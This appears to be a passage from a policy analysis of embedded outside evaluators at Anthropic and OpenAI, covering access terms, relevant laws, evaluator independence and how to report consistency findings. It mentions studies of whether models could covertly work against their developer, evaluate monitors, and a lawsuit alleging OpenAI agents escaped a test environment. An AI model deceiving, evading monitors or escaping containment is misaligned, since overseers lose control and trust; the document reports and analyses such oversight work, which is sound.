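Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

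Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

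Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

METR published its first assessment under the new terms on 5 November. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which parts are missing, though they still have to trust METR's judgement on them.

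#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The company's four outside assessors each have a different task. The table combines terms that Mowshowitz quotes with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and adds the part of a consistency check that each assessor could help with.

| Assessor | Task | Entry it could help settle |
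|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitors | Whether alignment tests and monitoring work during research |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks studying OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Whether those tests measure what the strategy relies on |
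| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct training | Probably little, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Critics objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, and that Transluce can work only with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

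NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

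Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge is a question of compliance. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not meet the pledge, and he notes that OpenAI mentioned only its commitments under a White House accord in its announcement. A fair entry would read "Not met so far. OpenAI calls this a first phase."

The pilot is still useful for a consistency check, since three of the four assessors will test assumptions that OpenAI's strategy depends on. Apollo's four claims about subversion are particularly close to the kind of list a reviewer would draw up. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing all such work to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

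But an evaluator who tests a claim may never check whether the list of claims is complete. If Calder had experts spend four months attacking its biology filter, their report could be excellent and still not mention the theft of model weights. Someone with only Calder's public documents would find that gap in an afternoon. The two kinds of reviewer can help each other. For example, a public reviewer could send METR the entries marked "not shown" in Anthropic's table, and METR could answer some of them with a yes or no, without revealing anything confidential.

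Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Laws and the White House accord

Laws on advanced AI mostly address whether labs comply with their own safety frameworks. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, an investigator can compare what a lab did with what it wrote in its framework. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither law provides for checking whether the framework follows from the lab's own account of the danger.

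The part of the California act that comes closest to covering strategy is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It might apply if Calder told the public that it relied on secure weights while knowing it had no plan to secure them. An honest oversight would probably not violate it.

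The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by committing companies that sign it to regularly assess both whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. A company could discover an inconsistency while judging adequacy, but the code does not require it to assess consistency separately.

Older laws may also apply to some statements of strategy. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

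OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The case compares OpenAI's assurances with its conduct, which is close to a compliance check. It could also help with a consistency check if it brings internal plans into the public record.

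The leaders of several large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but questions about funding, access and reporting remain open, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI says that under the accord it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor could examine all of those controls without asking whether they are the ones OpenAI's strategy needs.

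A law could close this gap with little extra work. It could require each developer to publish a tracing table with its framework, and require an auditor to confirm that every item in the table exists. The auditor would not need to judge whether the strategy was wise. A company could still fill the table with weak links, but outsiders could see and criticise them.

### Independence

Labs choose their own evaluators, control their access and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation that reviews a risk report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same rule applies to the individual reviewers and their managers, who also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone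 who works there.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, may not fully meet these standards. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

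Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, so the choice may satisfy the criterion on dependence. The stricter rule covers only reviewers of risk reports. If Anthropic chose Accenture to review those reports, Anthropic would have to explain why a joint business group is not a financial interest.

OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar question about independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work. Declining the sale is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of a future sale could discourage harsh findings. OpenAI's terms for the pilot cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

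Non-profits can avoid some of these problems if they have other funding. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs the labs' permission to enter, and a lab can withdraw that permission or offer a rival evaluator better terms.

Confidentiality rules can also discourage employees from speaking to evaluators. Before the pilot began, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation. Whoever is right, an evaluator should publish how many employees it interviewed, who chose them, and whether anyone from the lab was present.

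A reviewer who uses only public documents has no contract with the lab to protect but may have other interests, such as a job at a rival lab or involvement in a campaign to ban the technology. The reviewer should disclose these interests, but they matter less than an embedded evaluator's would, because any reader can repeat the check from the same documents.

### Writing up a finding

A finding should be short enough for the lab to answer point by point. The example below is about the alignment goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026.

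| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Research will make AI safe if that is possible, and give warning if it is not. Stated in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). |
| Item | The alignment section of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of 19 October 2026. |
| Mismatch | The section contains no dated goal, so outsiders have no milestone for judging progress on alignment. Anthropic still assesses its models, so the claim has some support. |
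| Confidence | High that the published Roadmap has no dated alignment goal. Moderate that this weakens support for the claim. |
| Lab's explanation | Anthropic is considering which alignment goals are most effective and plans to publish more of its thinking. It will keep the public constitution up to date. |
| Lab's reply | The date of the reviewer's question, with Anthropic's answer in full or "no reply" and the date. |
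| What would resolve it | A new dated goal with a stated test of success, or a published argument that dated goals do not help alignment research. |

The confidence entry has two parts because a reviewer can be sure of what a document contains but unsure how much it matters. Here the second part is only moderate because the assessments might provide all the warning the strategy needs. The reviewer should use "high" only for a finding that rests on the lab's own words in a governing document. An inferred claim or a disputed reading lowers the confidence to moderate. If the redacted text might contain the missing item, the confidence is low.

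By this standard, a reviewer could report with high confidence that OpenAI "has published no minimum" level of monitorability, but only with low confidence that it "has no minimum", since OpenAI may use one internally. Apollo's report on detectability might help settle whether it does. For Google DeepMind, the reviewer should leave the empty row on supervising more capable models at "not shown" until they have searched the company's newer reports and asked about it.

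The reviewer should write the headline as carefully as the table. "Anthropic has no dated alignment goal" is accurate, while "Anthropic abandons alignment" is false. Before publication, the reviewer should send the full text to the lab and give every lab the same amount of time to answer, perhaps two weeks. If the lab identifies a document the reviewer missed, the reviewer should correct the finding. If the lab only disagrees about how important the mismatch is, the reviewer should print the disagreement and keep the finding.

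Published findings, like safety plans, also need dates and a record of changes. If Anthropic set a new alignment goal in January, the reviewer would mark the finding "resolved", add the date and a link to the goal, and keep the original text. The reviewer would then apply the same tests to the new goal, starting with whether meeting it would show that Anthropic's assessments can catch a model that hides its faults.
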